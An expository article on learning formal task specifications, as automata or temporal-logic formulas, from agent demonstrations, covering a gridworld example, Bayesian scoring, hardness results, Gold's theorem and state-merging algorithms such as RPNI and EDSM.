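# Inferring specifications from an agent's behaviour: why the search explodes and how it is kept tractable

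## What does it mean to infer a specification from behaviour?

Specification inference is the problem of working out, from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which rule the agent was trying to satisfy. The rule, or specification, divides complete behaviours into those that fulfil the task and those that do not. Researchers usually write it as an automaton, a formula of temporal logic or a program. The field grew out of grammatical inference, the search for a grammar or automaton that fits a given set of strings, and inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a numerical reward that an observed agent seems to maximise. Specification inference is useful because engineers need formal specifications to verify a system or to synthesise a controller for it. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that writing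 these by hand gets harder and more error-prone as the system grows.

### A gridworld with a hidden rule

A toy problem shows how the inference works. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) set it on an 8x8 grid. A robot moves up, down, left or right. Red tiles are lava, yellow tiles recharge the battery, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. On each step, wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32, whichever move it chose. The robot has to reach a recharge tile without touching lava, and if it gets wet it has to dry off before it recharges.

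Four states are enough to keep track of this:

| Current state | red | yellow | blue | brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | failed | done | wet | dry |
| wet | failed | failed | wet | dry |
| done (accepting) | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

White tiles change nothing. The table simplifies the published task in one respect, which is that the first recharge decides the episode's outcome. In the 2018 wording, the robot must avoid lava at every step, so it fails if it enters lava even after recharging.

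The table is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols (here the four colours), a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a sequence if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. The sequence "blue, brown, yellow" takes the machine above from dry to wet to dry to done, so the machine accepts it. The sequence "blue, yellow" ends in failed, so the machine rejects it.

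Such a sequence is a trace. A full trace lists the cells the robot occupied and the actions it chose. The automaton needs only a shorter form, which lists the colours of those cells. The world that produces the traces is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the cells), a start state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. If a robot in the middle of the grid tries to go left, it moves one cell left with probability 31/32 and one cell down with probability 1/32. Textbook MDPs also include a reward, but the inference literature leaves it out because the agent's objective is what has to be inferred. The MDP's state is only the robot's current cell. Whether the robot is wet depends on where it has been, so only the automaton keeps track of it.

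Linear temporal logic (LTL) offers a second way to write the same task. It adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time: X ("next"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The formula p U q holds if q becomes true at some point and p holds at every step before that. For traces that stop at the first recharge, the robot's task is

F yellow ∧ G ¬red ∧ G (blue → (¬yellow U brown)).

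The last part is the drying rule, which says that after any contact with water, the robot must not enter a recharge tile until it has visited a drying tile. Logicians first defined LTL on infinite sequences, but robot episodes are finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi studied the finite version and found it less expressive than it looks. Every formula of this finite-trace LTL translates into a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, a result that *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses to build robot planners. But some DFAs have no equivalent formula, such as the two-state DFA that accepts exactly the traces with an even number of water tiles.

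An observer who wants to infer the task must also define the candidate class, the set of allowed answers, which much of the literature calls the concept class. For the gridworld, it might contain every DFA over the four colours, which is an infinite set. If the observer already knows that the robot must recharge and avoid lava, it might contain only the DFAs that enforce those two rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran their 2021 experiments with both classes. They also distinguish a specification, meaning the set of traces it accepts, from its description. Only the description has a length, and one specification has many descriptions because an automaton can always carry redundant states.

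### Evidence without labels

Suppose an observer who knows about lava and recharging, but not the drying rule, watches one episode from the 2021 paper. The robot tries to move left, the wind pushes it into the water, and it walks to a brown tile, then heads down the grid. The recording stops before the robot reaches a yellow tile. A direct path from the water to a recharge tile was open the whole time.

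If the task were only "recharge and avoid lava", the detour would be hard to explain, because it adds moves and each extra move exposes the robot to the wind again. A sensible robot would take the detour if the task also included the drying rule. The detour is therefore evidence that the shorter route was forbidden, even though nobody marked any trace as right or wrong.

This differs from learning from labelled examples, where each trace is marked positive if it fulfils the specification and negative if it violates it. A candidate is consistent with the examples if it accepts all the positive ones and rejects all the negative ones. Labels are in one way stronger evidence than demonstrations, but a positive label on the detour would not help here, because "blue, brown, yellow" is acceptable under both the plain task and the task with the drying rule. To tell the two apart by labels, a teacher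 would have to produce the shortcut "blue, yellow" and mark it negative. A demonstration of the detour lets the observer distinguish them without a teacher, provided the observer has a model of the world that shows what else the robot could have done.

A demonstration can even fail at the task it is meant to show. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) describes a robot that tries to go around some red tiles to a yellow one, but is blown off course and never succeeds. The moves it attempted still show what it intended. A learner that treated the recording as a positive example would draw a false conclusion.

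Papers use "demonstration" in different senses. Fahim and colleagues use it for traces already sorted into positive and negative. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) assumes that every demonstration satisfies the task, so each is in effect labelled positive, and it uses a known safety rule in place of negative traces, of which there could be infinitely many. The gridworld requires a stricter sense, in which a demonstration is a trace from an agent pursuing an unknown specification, with no guarantee of success or completeness.

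### Likelihood times prior

The reasoning about the detour has a standard Bayesian form. Write M for the MDP, Φ for the candidate class and ξ₁, …, ξₘ for the demonstrations. The task is to find the specification φ in Φ that maximises

Pr(ξ₁, …, ξₘ | φ, M) · P(φ).

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent pursuing φ in this world would have produced these traces. For a single trace, it is the product, over all time steps, of two probabilities: that the agent picks the action it did, and that the world then responds as it did. The second probability does not depend on φ, so it cancels when candidates are compared. The gust that pushed the robot into the water, for example, was equally improbable under every candidate. Candidates therefore differ in likelihood only by how well they predict the agent's choices. Predicting those choices requires a model of an agent that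 is competent at the task but fallible, and researchers have tried several such models.

The second factor is the prior, which usually favours short specifications. Without this preference, the search could settle on a specification that accepts only the recorded paths, which would make the recordings very likely but be useless anywhere else. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues let the prior probability fall exponentially with the length of the description. For an automaton with n states and m transitions that change the state, that length grows roughly as m log n. The plain task needs three states and two such transitions. Adding the drying rule raises this to four states and six transitions, so the longer specification has a lower prior probability and is preferred only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely.

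Suppose a robot that has fallen in the water makes the detour one time in twenty if it has no drying rule, and nine times in ten if it has one. A single detour then favours the drying rule by 18 to 1. If the prior favours the plain task by 100 to 1 because it is shorter, the plain task is still more probable. A second, independent detour raises the ratio to 324 to 1, which makes the drying rule more probable.

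Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best candidate has the smallest total of description length and surprise (the negative logarithm of the likelihood). The 2021 paper adds a weight that sets how much surprise counts relative to length. Fahim and colleagues take a closely related approach to labelled examples, looking for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than a set share of the traces.

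### Why not learn a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning already has good tools for explaining behaviour in terms of a reward, which is a number for each state that the agent adds up along its path, usually with a discount for delay. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. This is a problem in the gridworld, because a wet robot gets the same reward for reaching a yellow tile as a dry one. Rewarding visits to brown tiles would not fix this, because it would send dry robots there too.

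In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that the problem is general. For example, suppose an agent in a world with two states and two actions must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. Any Markovian reward that makes both of them optimal also makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat a single action are optimal too. No Markovian reward therefore makes only the intended two policies optimal. For a similar reason, no Markovian reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the position.

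These results are narrower than they may sound. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear, they concern rewards that are Markovian in the same state space as the task. Add a "wet" flag to the robot's state and the drying rule becomes an ordinary reward. A designer who knows the task can do that. An observer who is trying to infer the task does not know which flag to add, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe, and adding the entire history to be safe makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode. An automaton avoids this because the relevant memory is part of what the search returns. (A reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards, has the same advantage.)

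Specifications are also easy to combine. The conjunction of two specifications accepts only the traces that both accept, so a robot that satisfies it satisfies each. In the 2018 experiment, the robot already had the specification "recharge and avoid lava", learned the drying rule from five demonstrations, and joined the two with an "and". In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) also consider regulation, where a rule against speeding when children are present should be added to whatever a vehicle has learned, without retraining. Rewards can't be combined this way. If two rewards are added, the resulting behaviour depends on their relative scales and on the discount rate, and a large enough bonus for recharging can outweigh the penalty for walking through lava.

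A reward fitted on one map can fail when the map changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues took the water and drying tiles out of their 2018 gridworld and used a standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to fit a reward for "recharge and avoid lava". With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged. But when they removed only the charging tile in the top left corner, the path with the highest discounted reward ran through lava. At that discount, a payoff ten steps away keeps only about 2 per cent of its value, so a safe detour can easily lose more reward than crossing one lava tile. The specification G ¬red ∧ F yellow does not trade lava against distance, and on the new map it is simply satisfied by a different set of traces.

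*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a reward can fail however well its penalty is chosen. An agent should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever touching a bad state. Action 1 passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action 2 reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p and enters a bad state forever with probability p. Action 2 is always the right choice, since action 1 never succeeds. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r, and the discount is 0.8. Action 2 then has the higher discounted sum only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The expected penalty from the risk of being stuck in a bad state forever exceeds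 the penalty for a single step in one. The formula ¬bad U goal ranks the actions correctly at both values of p. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

Specifications also have weaknesses. A yes-or-no verdict cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", though the 2018 paper notes that "win the race" will often produce the same behaviour. Littman and colleagues object that, to satisfy "stay in a good state forever", an agent may need to know whether a transition probability is exactly 1 or slightly less, which no finite amount of experience can settle. They propose a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random. The gridworld papers avoid the problem more simply by judging episodes of bounded length, over which a small error in the probabilities makes only a small difference.

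### Two separate costs

The larger drawback for inference is that specifications are discrete. A learner can adjust a reward's numbers slightly in whichever direction improves the fit, but it can't make such gradual changes to an automaton like the one for the drying rule. It has to search through separate candidates instead, which creates two difficulties.

The number of candidate specifications rises steeply with the size allowed, and scoring even one candidate can be slow. To compute a likelihood, the learner must work out how an agent with that task would behave after each relevant history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that doing this naively takes time exponential in the length of the episode. Even on a toy grid, planning for each new automaton took most of the running time in the 2021 experiments. An exhaustive search takes the number of candidates multiplied by the time to score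 each one, so it can be impractical when the candidates are few but slow to score, or quick to score but infinite in number.

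## How fast does the number of candidates grow, and is the difficulty inherent?

A DFA with n states and k symbols has a transition table with kn entries, one for each pair of state and symbol, and each entry can be any of the n states. That gives n^(kn) ways to fill in the table. Each state can also be accepting or not, which multiplies the number by 2^n. With the start state fixed, an observer therefore has n^(kn) · 2^n tables to choose from. For the four colours of the gridworld, the numbers are:

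| States | Tables | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 3 | 4,251,528 | 4 milliseconds |
| 4 | 2^36, about 69 billion | 69 seconds |
| 5 | about 3 × 10^15 | 35 days |
| 6 | about 3 × 10^20 | 9,600 years |

The drying rule's four-state machine appears six times among the 69 billion tables, because the three states other than the start state can be named in 3! ways without changing its behaviour. In general, renaming produces (n − 1)! copies of every n-state automaton whose states are all reachable. Other tables are redundant because they contain unreachable states or two states that behave alike. The 1,024 two-state tables therefore represent 482 distinct specifications, and the 4.25 million three-state tables represent 1,353,214.

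These savings don't change the growth much. In some automata, red tiles move the machine through all n states in a loop and only the start state accepts. The number of further reds needed to reach acceptance then identifies the current state, so each choice of transitions for the other k − 1 symbols gives a different specification. These automata alone give n^((k−1)n) specifications, which with four symbols is 16.8 million for four states and 30.5 billion for five.

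Formulas multiply too. The usual measure of a formula's size is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, where each proposition and each operator is one node. The top node is either a unary operator with one smaller formula below it, or a binary operator with two. With p propositions, u unary operators and b binary ones, the number T(s) of formulas of size s is therefore

T(1) = p, and T(s) = u · T(s − 1) + b · [T(1)·T(s − 2) + T(2)·T(s − 3) + … + T(s − 2)·T(1)].

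With the four colours as propositions, ¬, X, F and G as unary operators, and ∧, → and U as binary ones, there are 4 formulas of size 1, 16 of size 2, 112 of size 3, 6,784 of size 5 and 4,645,888 of size 8. As formulas get larger, the factor by which each extra node multiplies the count approaches u + 2√(bp), or about 10.9, where u, b and p are the numbers of unary operators, binary operators and propositions. The formula for the full gridworld task has 14 nodes, and about 3.6 trillion formulas have that size.

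Many of these formulas are equivalent, such as F yellow and F F yellow, but again the number of non-equivalent ones grows exponentially with size. A formula that spells out the first r colours of a trace, such as blue ∧ X(brown ∧ X yellow), has 3r − 2 nodes. There are 4^r formulas of this kind, and no two are equivalent. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice exhaustive enumeration cannot go much beyond size 8, even if the program keeps only one formula from each group that agrees on all the given traces.

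### Few examples, much computation

A huge candidate class does not by itself require a huge amount of data. Suppose a teacher labels m traces, each an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and the true specification is one of N candidates. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of the traces from that distribution. A given bad candidate agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad candidate does so is at most N times as large. Setting N · e^(−εm) equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

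m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the chance that any bad candidate is still consistent is at most δ. For the 2^36 four-state tables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 280 examples. Five states need 387 and six need 502. Going from four states to six multiplies the number of candidates by more than four billion but less than doubles the number of examples, because the formula depends on N only through its logarithm.

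The difficulty is therefore computational rather than statistical. A few hundred labelled traces are enough to choose well among 69 billion automata, but it is hard to find an automaton that fits the traces.

The guarantee covers accuracy only on the distribution that produced the examples. If fewer than one trace in ten breaks the drying rule without also touching lava, the plain task "recharge and avoid lava" meets the target of ε = 0.1, and the learner may never find the drying rule. If only one trace in a thousand does so, the learner needs an ε of about 0.001 and about 28,000 examples. The calculation also assumes that the examples are labelled and drawn independently, but demonstrations are neither labelled nor independent.

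### Why the smallest consistent automaton is hard to find

A consistent automaton exists whenever no trace carries both labels. The learner can merge the common beginnings of the traces into a prefix tree, make the end of each positive trace an accepting state, and send every other trace to a rejecting state. This automaton only records the examples, so a useful learner looks for a small one. The problem is then to decide, given the labelled examples and a number n, whether there is a consistent DFA with at most n states.

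Such a DFA is easy to check by running it on the examples. The question therefore belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

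Hardness proofs of this kind work by reduction: they translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, review a short reduction that Zhang published in 2020. It starts from graph colouring, where the task is to colour the vertices of a graph with at most K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The alphabet gets one symbol for each vertex and one for each edge, and the examples are:

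- the empty string, which is positive;
- each vertex symbol alone, which is negative;
- for each edge, the symbol of its lower-numbered endpoint followed by the edge's symbol, which is positive;
- for each edge, the symbol of its higher-numbered endpoint followed by the edge's symbol, which is negative.

In any consistent automaton, each vertex symbol leads from the start state to a rejecting state, which we can treat as the vertex's colour. If two neighbouring vertices led to the same state, the symbol for their shared edge would then give both the same verdict. The labels require different verdicts, so neighbours must get different colours. An automaton with K + 1 states has at most K rejecting states, because at least one state must accept, so it gives a valid colouring with at most K colours. Conversely, any valid colouring with K colours provides the transitions for a consistent automaton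 with K + 1 states. A triangle needs three colours, so the smallest automaton consistent with its ten examples has four states. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest automaton would therefore give a fast algorithm for graph colouring, which is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP).

This reduction uses an alphabet that grows with the graph, while the gridworld has only four colours. The problem remains NP-complete with just two symbols, although some published proofs of this are flawed. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that Gold and Angluin worked with Mealy machines, which attach the verdict to transitions instead of states and can need fewer states. For example, a Mealy machine needs one state to accept exactly the strings that end in a given symbol, while a DFA needs two. Two later adaptations of Gold's proof to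 DFAs, one of them in a standard textbook, overlooked this difference. Lingg and colleagues found counterexamples to both, including an unsatisfiable logical formula for which one construction still allows a consistent automaton.

Their corrected proof uses the loop from the counting argument above. In its examples, the empty string and a repeated k times are positive, while shorter runs of a are negative. This forces any consistent automaton with at most k states to have exactly k, arranged in a loop. Some of these states stand for the clauses of a logical formula and the others for its variables. Further examples force the symbol b to lead from each clause to one of its variables, and from there to the accepting state only if that variable is true. Filling in the b transitions then amounts to finding values that make the formula true, which is satisfiability, another NP-complete problem.

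The problem remains NP-complete even if the learner gets a verdict after every step of a trace. Dumitru and colleagues show this for the case where the examples are every prefix of one binary string, each with its label. This corresponds to watching a single run without ever being able to reset the system.

### Would a slightly larger automaton do?

The sample-size bound does not require the smallest automaton. Even a consistent automaton with the square of the minimum number of states would generalise from a polynomial number of examples. But Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (1993), proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fewer than opt^c states for any constant c, where opt is the smallest possible number. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee fewer than opt² states, which is 10,000 when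 opt is 100, or fewer than opt³, which is a million. The result holds even for an alphabet of two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a regular expression, a regular grammar, or a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same symbol.

*Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit that is about as strong as it can be. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of M^(1−ε) of the smallest automaton consistent with the sample, where M is the size of the sample and ε is any constant above zero. The prefix tree, which just stores the sample, already comes within a factor proportional to M. In the worst case, then, an efficient algorithm can guarantee hardly any more compression than memorising the examples.

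Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning remains hard even if the learner can produce any program that predicts the verdicts well, such as a neural network, instead of an automaton. Their argument uses public-key cryptosystems, in which anyone can encrypt messages but only the holder of the private key can decrypt them. An attacker can therefore produce any number of labelled examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each ciphertext with one bit of the original. If the ciphertexts are written out in a suitably expanded form, a DFA of polynomial size with the private key built into it can compute this bit. An efficient learner that predicted the bit for new ciphertexts, even slightly better than by guessing, could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem or to factor a class of large numbers.

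This result is stronger than NP-hardness in one way, because it applies whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. But it rests on a stronger assumption, since factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP. It also concerns learners that must succeed on every distribution of traces, including those designed to make learning hard.

### Temporal logic has easy and hard fragments

Because automata are so hard to learn, one alternative is to search for formulas, whose syntax gives the search more structure. To see how far this helps, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest formula consistent with the examples, for every combination of the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation.

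One of the reductions starts from the hitting set problem, which asks for the smallest set of items that includes at least one member of each given group. For example, a robot might be able to visit landmarks A, B, C and D, each only at one particular time step. One successful trace visits A and B, another visits B and C, and a third visits C and D. The failed trace visits none. The formula F(B ∨ C) separates the successes from the failure with four nodes, and {B, C} is a smallest set that includes at least one landmark from each successful trace.

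The connection holds in general. If a separating formula mentioned none of the landmarks on some successful trace, it would also hold on the failed trace, because the two traces differ only at steps where landmarks appear. So the formula must mention at least one landmark from every group. A formula with 2k nodes can contain at most k landmarks, so a separating formula of size 2k exists exactly when k landmarks are enough to cover every group. An algorithm that always found the smallest formula would therefore solve the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

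This reduction needs many landmarks. If the alphabet is fixed, as with the four colours, learning formulas from F and ∨ becomes polynomial. The full classification for fixed alphabets depends on four pairs of operators: {X, ∧}, {X, ∨}, {F, ∧} and {G, ∨}. A fragment that contains none of them is learnable in polynomial time, and any fragment that contains at least one is NP-complete, already with two or three letters. Even the plain gridworld task, F yellow ∧ G ¬red, uses F and ∧, so it falls on the hard side. (The hardness proof for that pair still applies if the formula can negate individual letters, as this one does.)

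The drying rule also uses U, which the classification leaves out. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) covers the full logic, including U, with a reduction from satisfiability. In their setting, though, traces are infinite, several propositions can hold at once, and the number of propositions can grow with the input. For finite traces over a fixed alphabet, Mascle and colleagues list the case with U as an open problem. One obstacle is that nobody has shown that the smallest separating formula always has polynomial size when U is allowed, as they proved for each of their own fragments. A follow-up by Bordais, Neider and Roy, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024), shows that in their setting even one binary operator, of any kind, makes learning NP-complete if formulas can use it without limit.

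The same work shows that if the number of binary operators has a fixed limit, the problem needs only logarithmic memory and so can be solved in polynomial time. A formula with few binary operators can be long only if it contains long chains of unary ones, and these chains can mostly be shortened. For example, F F means the same as F, and a chain of X's only has to be long enough to reach each distinct position in a trace. The gridworld formula has only four binary operators. However, the exponent of the polynomial rises with the limit, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow.

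Approximation is also easier for some formulas than for automata. For formulas built from X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that returns a formula at most three times as large as the smallest. This corrected an earlier paper by two of the three researchers, *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), which had claimed that no efficient algorithm could guarantee a ratio better than one that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. A logarithmic limit of this kind does hold for formulas built from F and ∧ if the alphabet can grow. For most other fragments, nobody knows how good an efficient approximation can be.

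### Learning from positive examples alone

All these results assume both positive and negative labels. With only positive labels, the learner lacks information that more computing power cannot supply. Gold proved this in 1967 using a model he called identification in the limit. In this model, a learner receives traces one at a time, and every trace that the specification accepts eventually appears. After each trace, the learner names a specification. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the correct one, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

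Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every member of a class that contains all finite sets of traces and at least one infinite set. The proof constructs a sequence that defeats any proposed learner:

1. Pick an infinite set L from the class and show the learner the first trace in L over and over. This is a legitimate presentation of the set that contains only that trace, so a successful learner must eventually name that set.
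2. Then add the second trace in L and repeat both until the learner names the set of two.
3. Continue in this way through all of L.

The resulting sequence contains every trace in L and no others, so it is a valid presentation of L. But the learner has changed its answer infinitely often, so it never settles on L.

The class of all DFAs over the four colours meets Gold's condition because, for any finite set of traces, some DFA accepts exactly that set. Adding negative examples removes the difficulty. A learner can then list all DFAs in a fixed order and always name the first one consistent with the examples so far. Some trace eventually contradicts each wrong candidate listed before the correct one, so the learner reaches the correct specification after finitely many changes, though this may take a very long time.

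A limit on size also avoids the theorem's conclusion, because there are only finitely many specifications with at most four states. Among those that accept every trace seen so far, a learner can choose one whose set of accepted traces does not strictly contain another's, and this procedure converges. The learner has to prefer the smallest set of traces rather than the smallest automaton, because the smallest automaton that accepts all the positive examples has a single state and accepts everything.

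Some methods therefore combine the two preferences. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) looks for a DFA with at most n states that accepts all the positive examples and at most a set number of other words up to a given length. This problem is well defined but also NP-hard, even with two symbols. For unlabelled demonstrations, the likelihood can similarly penalise specifications that accept too much, since one that accepts everything predicts the robot's detour poorly.

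### When learning is easy

The hardness results concern the worst case as the automaton or formula grows together with the data. For a fixed number of states, the list of tables is also fixed, and the time to test them all grows only in proportion to the data. Mascle and colleagues give a similar analysis for formulas. Enumerating every formula up to size k over an alphabet of |Σ| letters takes time proportional to at most (4|Σ| + 20)^k multiplied by the number and length of the traces. Long recordings are therefore much less of a problem for this kind of search than large specifications. (This applies to labelled traces, not to the slower scoring of unlabelled demonstrations.)

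The difficult samples are also unlike ordinary recordings. To encode graph colouring in binary strings, Dumitru and colleagues insert a run of zeros into every example, so long that most of the states are needed to count the zeros. Nothing suggests that robot tasks contain colouring problems encoded in this way. The theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every sample, but they don't establish how often hard samples occur in practice.

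The problem is easier when the sample labels every string up to a certain length. Dumitru and colleagues trace this line of work back to Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin, who gave a polynomial-time algorithm for such samples in 1973. Two different four-state automata always disagree on some string of at most six symbols, so labels for all 5,461 strings of up to six colours would fully determine the answer to the gridworld task. But the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the strings is missing.

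A well-chosen sample can be far smaller. In the gridworld, the empty trace leaves the machine dry, "blue" makes it wet, "yellow" takes it to done and "red" to failed. Three continuations are enough to distinguish these states:

| State | no continuation | yellow | brown, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | reject | accept | accept |
| wet | reject | reject | accept |
| done | accept | accept | accept |
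| failed | reject | reject | reject |

Suppose a teacher labels all twelve combinations of a starting trace and a continuation, and then all the combinations with one extra colour inserted between the two. Many coincide, leaving 43 distinct traces. Since each of the four starting traces has a different row of labels, they must lead to four different states in any consistent automaton. The row that follows each extra colour then shows which state that colour leads to. Only one automaton with four states or fewer fits all 43 labels, apart from the names of its states, and a learner can read off its transitions without searching.

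Researchers call a sample of this kind characteristic. Algorithms that merge the states of the prefix tree can also use one to find the smallest automaton in polynomial time. But the teacher must already know the automaton to choose such a sample, and the sample must include failures. A competent robot tries to avoid failures such as the trace "blue, yellow", which is one of the 43, so an observer who only watches the robot will seldom see them.

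## How can the smallest consistent automaton be found without listing them all?

An ordinary sample has far fewer well-chosen labels than the 43 that determine the gridworld automaton. Suppose a teacher has labelled only five traces. "Yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" are positive, while the empty trace, "blue" and "blue, yellow" are negative. Merging their common beginnings gives a prefix tree with six nodes:

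| Node | Trace so far | Label | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | negative | blue → 1, yellow → 2 |
| 1 | blue | negative | brown → 3, yellow → 4 |
| 2 | yellow | positive | none |
| 3 | blue, brown | none | yellow → 5 |
| 4 | blue, yellow | negative | none |
| 5 | blue, brown, yellow | positive | none |

Node 3 has no label because no example ends there, so the learner may decide whether it accepts.

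No two-state automaton fits these labels. The start state must reject, because the empty trace is negative, and yellow must lead from it to the other state, which accepts. "Blue" is negative, so blue must lead back to the start state, the only one that rejects. But then "blue, yellow" ends in the same state as "yellow", although their labels differ.

Three states are enough. In the dry state, blue leads to wet and yellow leads to done. In the wet state, brown leads back to dry and yellow changes nothing.

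The argument against two states rules out all 1,024 two-state tables without our having to check any of them. Practical learners automate this kind of reasoning by searching for conflicts between labels. Each conflict eliminates many automata at once.

The three-state machine still doesn't represent the drying rule, which needs a fourth state for failure. With only three states, a robot that recharges while wet can dry off and try again. Two more negative examples, "blue, yellow, yellow" and "blue, yellow, brown, yellow", would force the learner to add the fourth state.

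### Merging the nodes of the tree

State merging shrinks the prefix tree by combining its nodes. To merge two nodes, the learner replaces them with one node that has all their incoming and outgoing transitions. If the new node has two outgoing transitions of the same colour, the machine is no longer deterministic, so the learner must also merge the two nodes they lead to, and so on down the tree. If one of these forced merges joins a positive node to a negative one, the learner undoes the whole merge.

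José Oncina and Pedro García published the best-known version in 1992 under the name RPNI, for "regular positive and negative inference". It keeps a core of settled states, which at first contains only the root, and compares each node just outside the core with the states in it. (The literature calls the settled states red and the nodes next to them blue, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains.) If a node cannot merge with any settled state, it becomes a settled state itself. Taking shorter traces first, RPNI handles the example as follows:

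1. It tries to merge node 1 into node 0. Both are negative, but the merged node would have two yellow transitions, to nodes 2 and 4. Those nodes would have to merge too, and one is positive and the other negative. RPNI undoes the merge and makes node 1 a settled state (wet).
2. Node 2 is positive and both settled states are negative, so node 2 also becomes a settled state (done).
3. RPNI merges node 3 into node 0. This forces nodes 2 and 5 together, which is allowed because both are positive. Brown now leads from wet back to dry.
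4. It merges node 4 into node 0. Both are negative and node 4 has no transitions, so nothing conflicts. Yellow now leads from wet to dry.

The result has three states and fits all five labels, but the last merge is wrong. It makes a forbidden recharge equivalent to drying off, so the machine accepts "blue, yellow, yellow", which none of the five labels contradicts.

With a characteristic sample, such as the 43 labels for the gridworld in the previous section, RPNI avoids such mistakes. Whenever it tries to merge a node with the wrong settled state, one of the three continuations is labelled positive from one and negative from the other. The forced merges reach this conflict, so RPNI keeps only correct merges. Adding more correctly labelled traces does no harm, since they can only create more conflicts for wrong merges. RPNI therefore finds the correct automaton in polynomial time once the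 sample contains the right traces, but the learner cannot check whether the sample contains them.

When the sample is insufficient, the order of the merges matters. Suppose the five labels came from a different task, and the teacher also marked "blue, yellow, brown" positive and "blue, yellow, yellow" negative. RPNI still merges node 3 into node 0, because nothing conflicts at that point. Node 4 then can't merge with any of the three settled states, so RPNI adds a fourth. But a three-state automaton is also consistent with the labels if brown takes a wet robot straight to done.

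Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Kevin Lang, Barak Pearlmutter and Rodney Price published in 1998, finds the smaller automaton here. It scores each possible merge by counting the positive nodes that join other positive nodes and the negative nodes that join other negative nodes. Merging node 3 into node 0 scores one, because it joins nodes 2 and 5. Merging node 4 into node 1 scores two, because it also forces the node for "blue, yellow, yellow" into the same state. EDSM therefore makes that merge first and finishes with three states. Each pair of matching labels is a test that a wrong merge could have failed, so a merge that passes more tests is more likely to be right.

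The score works well when there is plenty of data. Heule and Verwer report in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* that in the 1997 Abbadingo competition, EDSM learned a 500-state automaton to about 99 per cent accuracy from 60,000 strings over two symbols. But on the hardest problems in a later competition, StaMinA, EDSM reached 52 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. The target automata in StaMinA had about 50 states, and the hardest problems combined 50 symbols with a sparse sample. With so many symbols and so few traces, a typical merge forces few others, which leaves little evidence to score.

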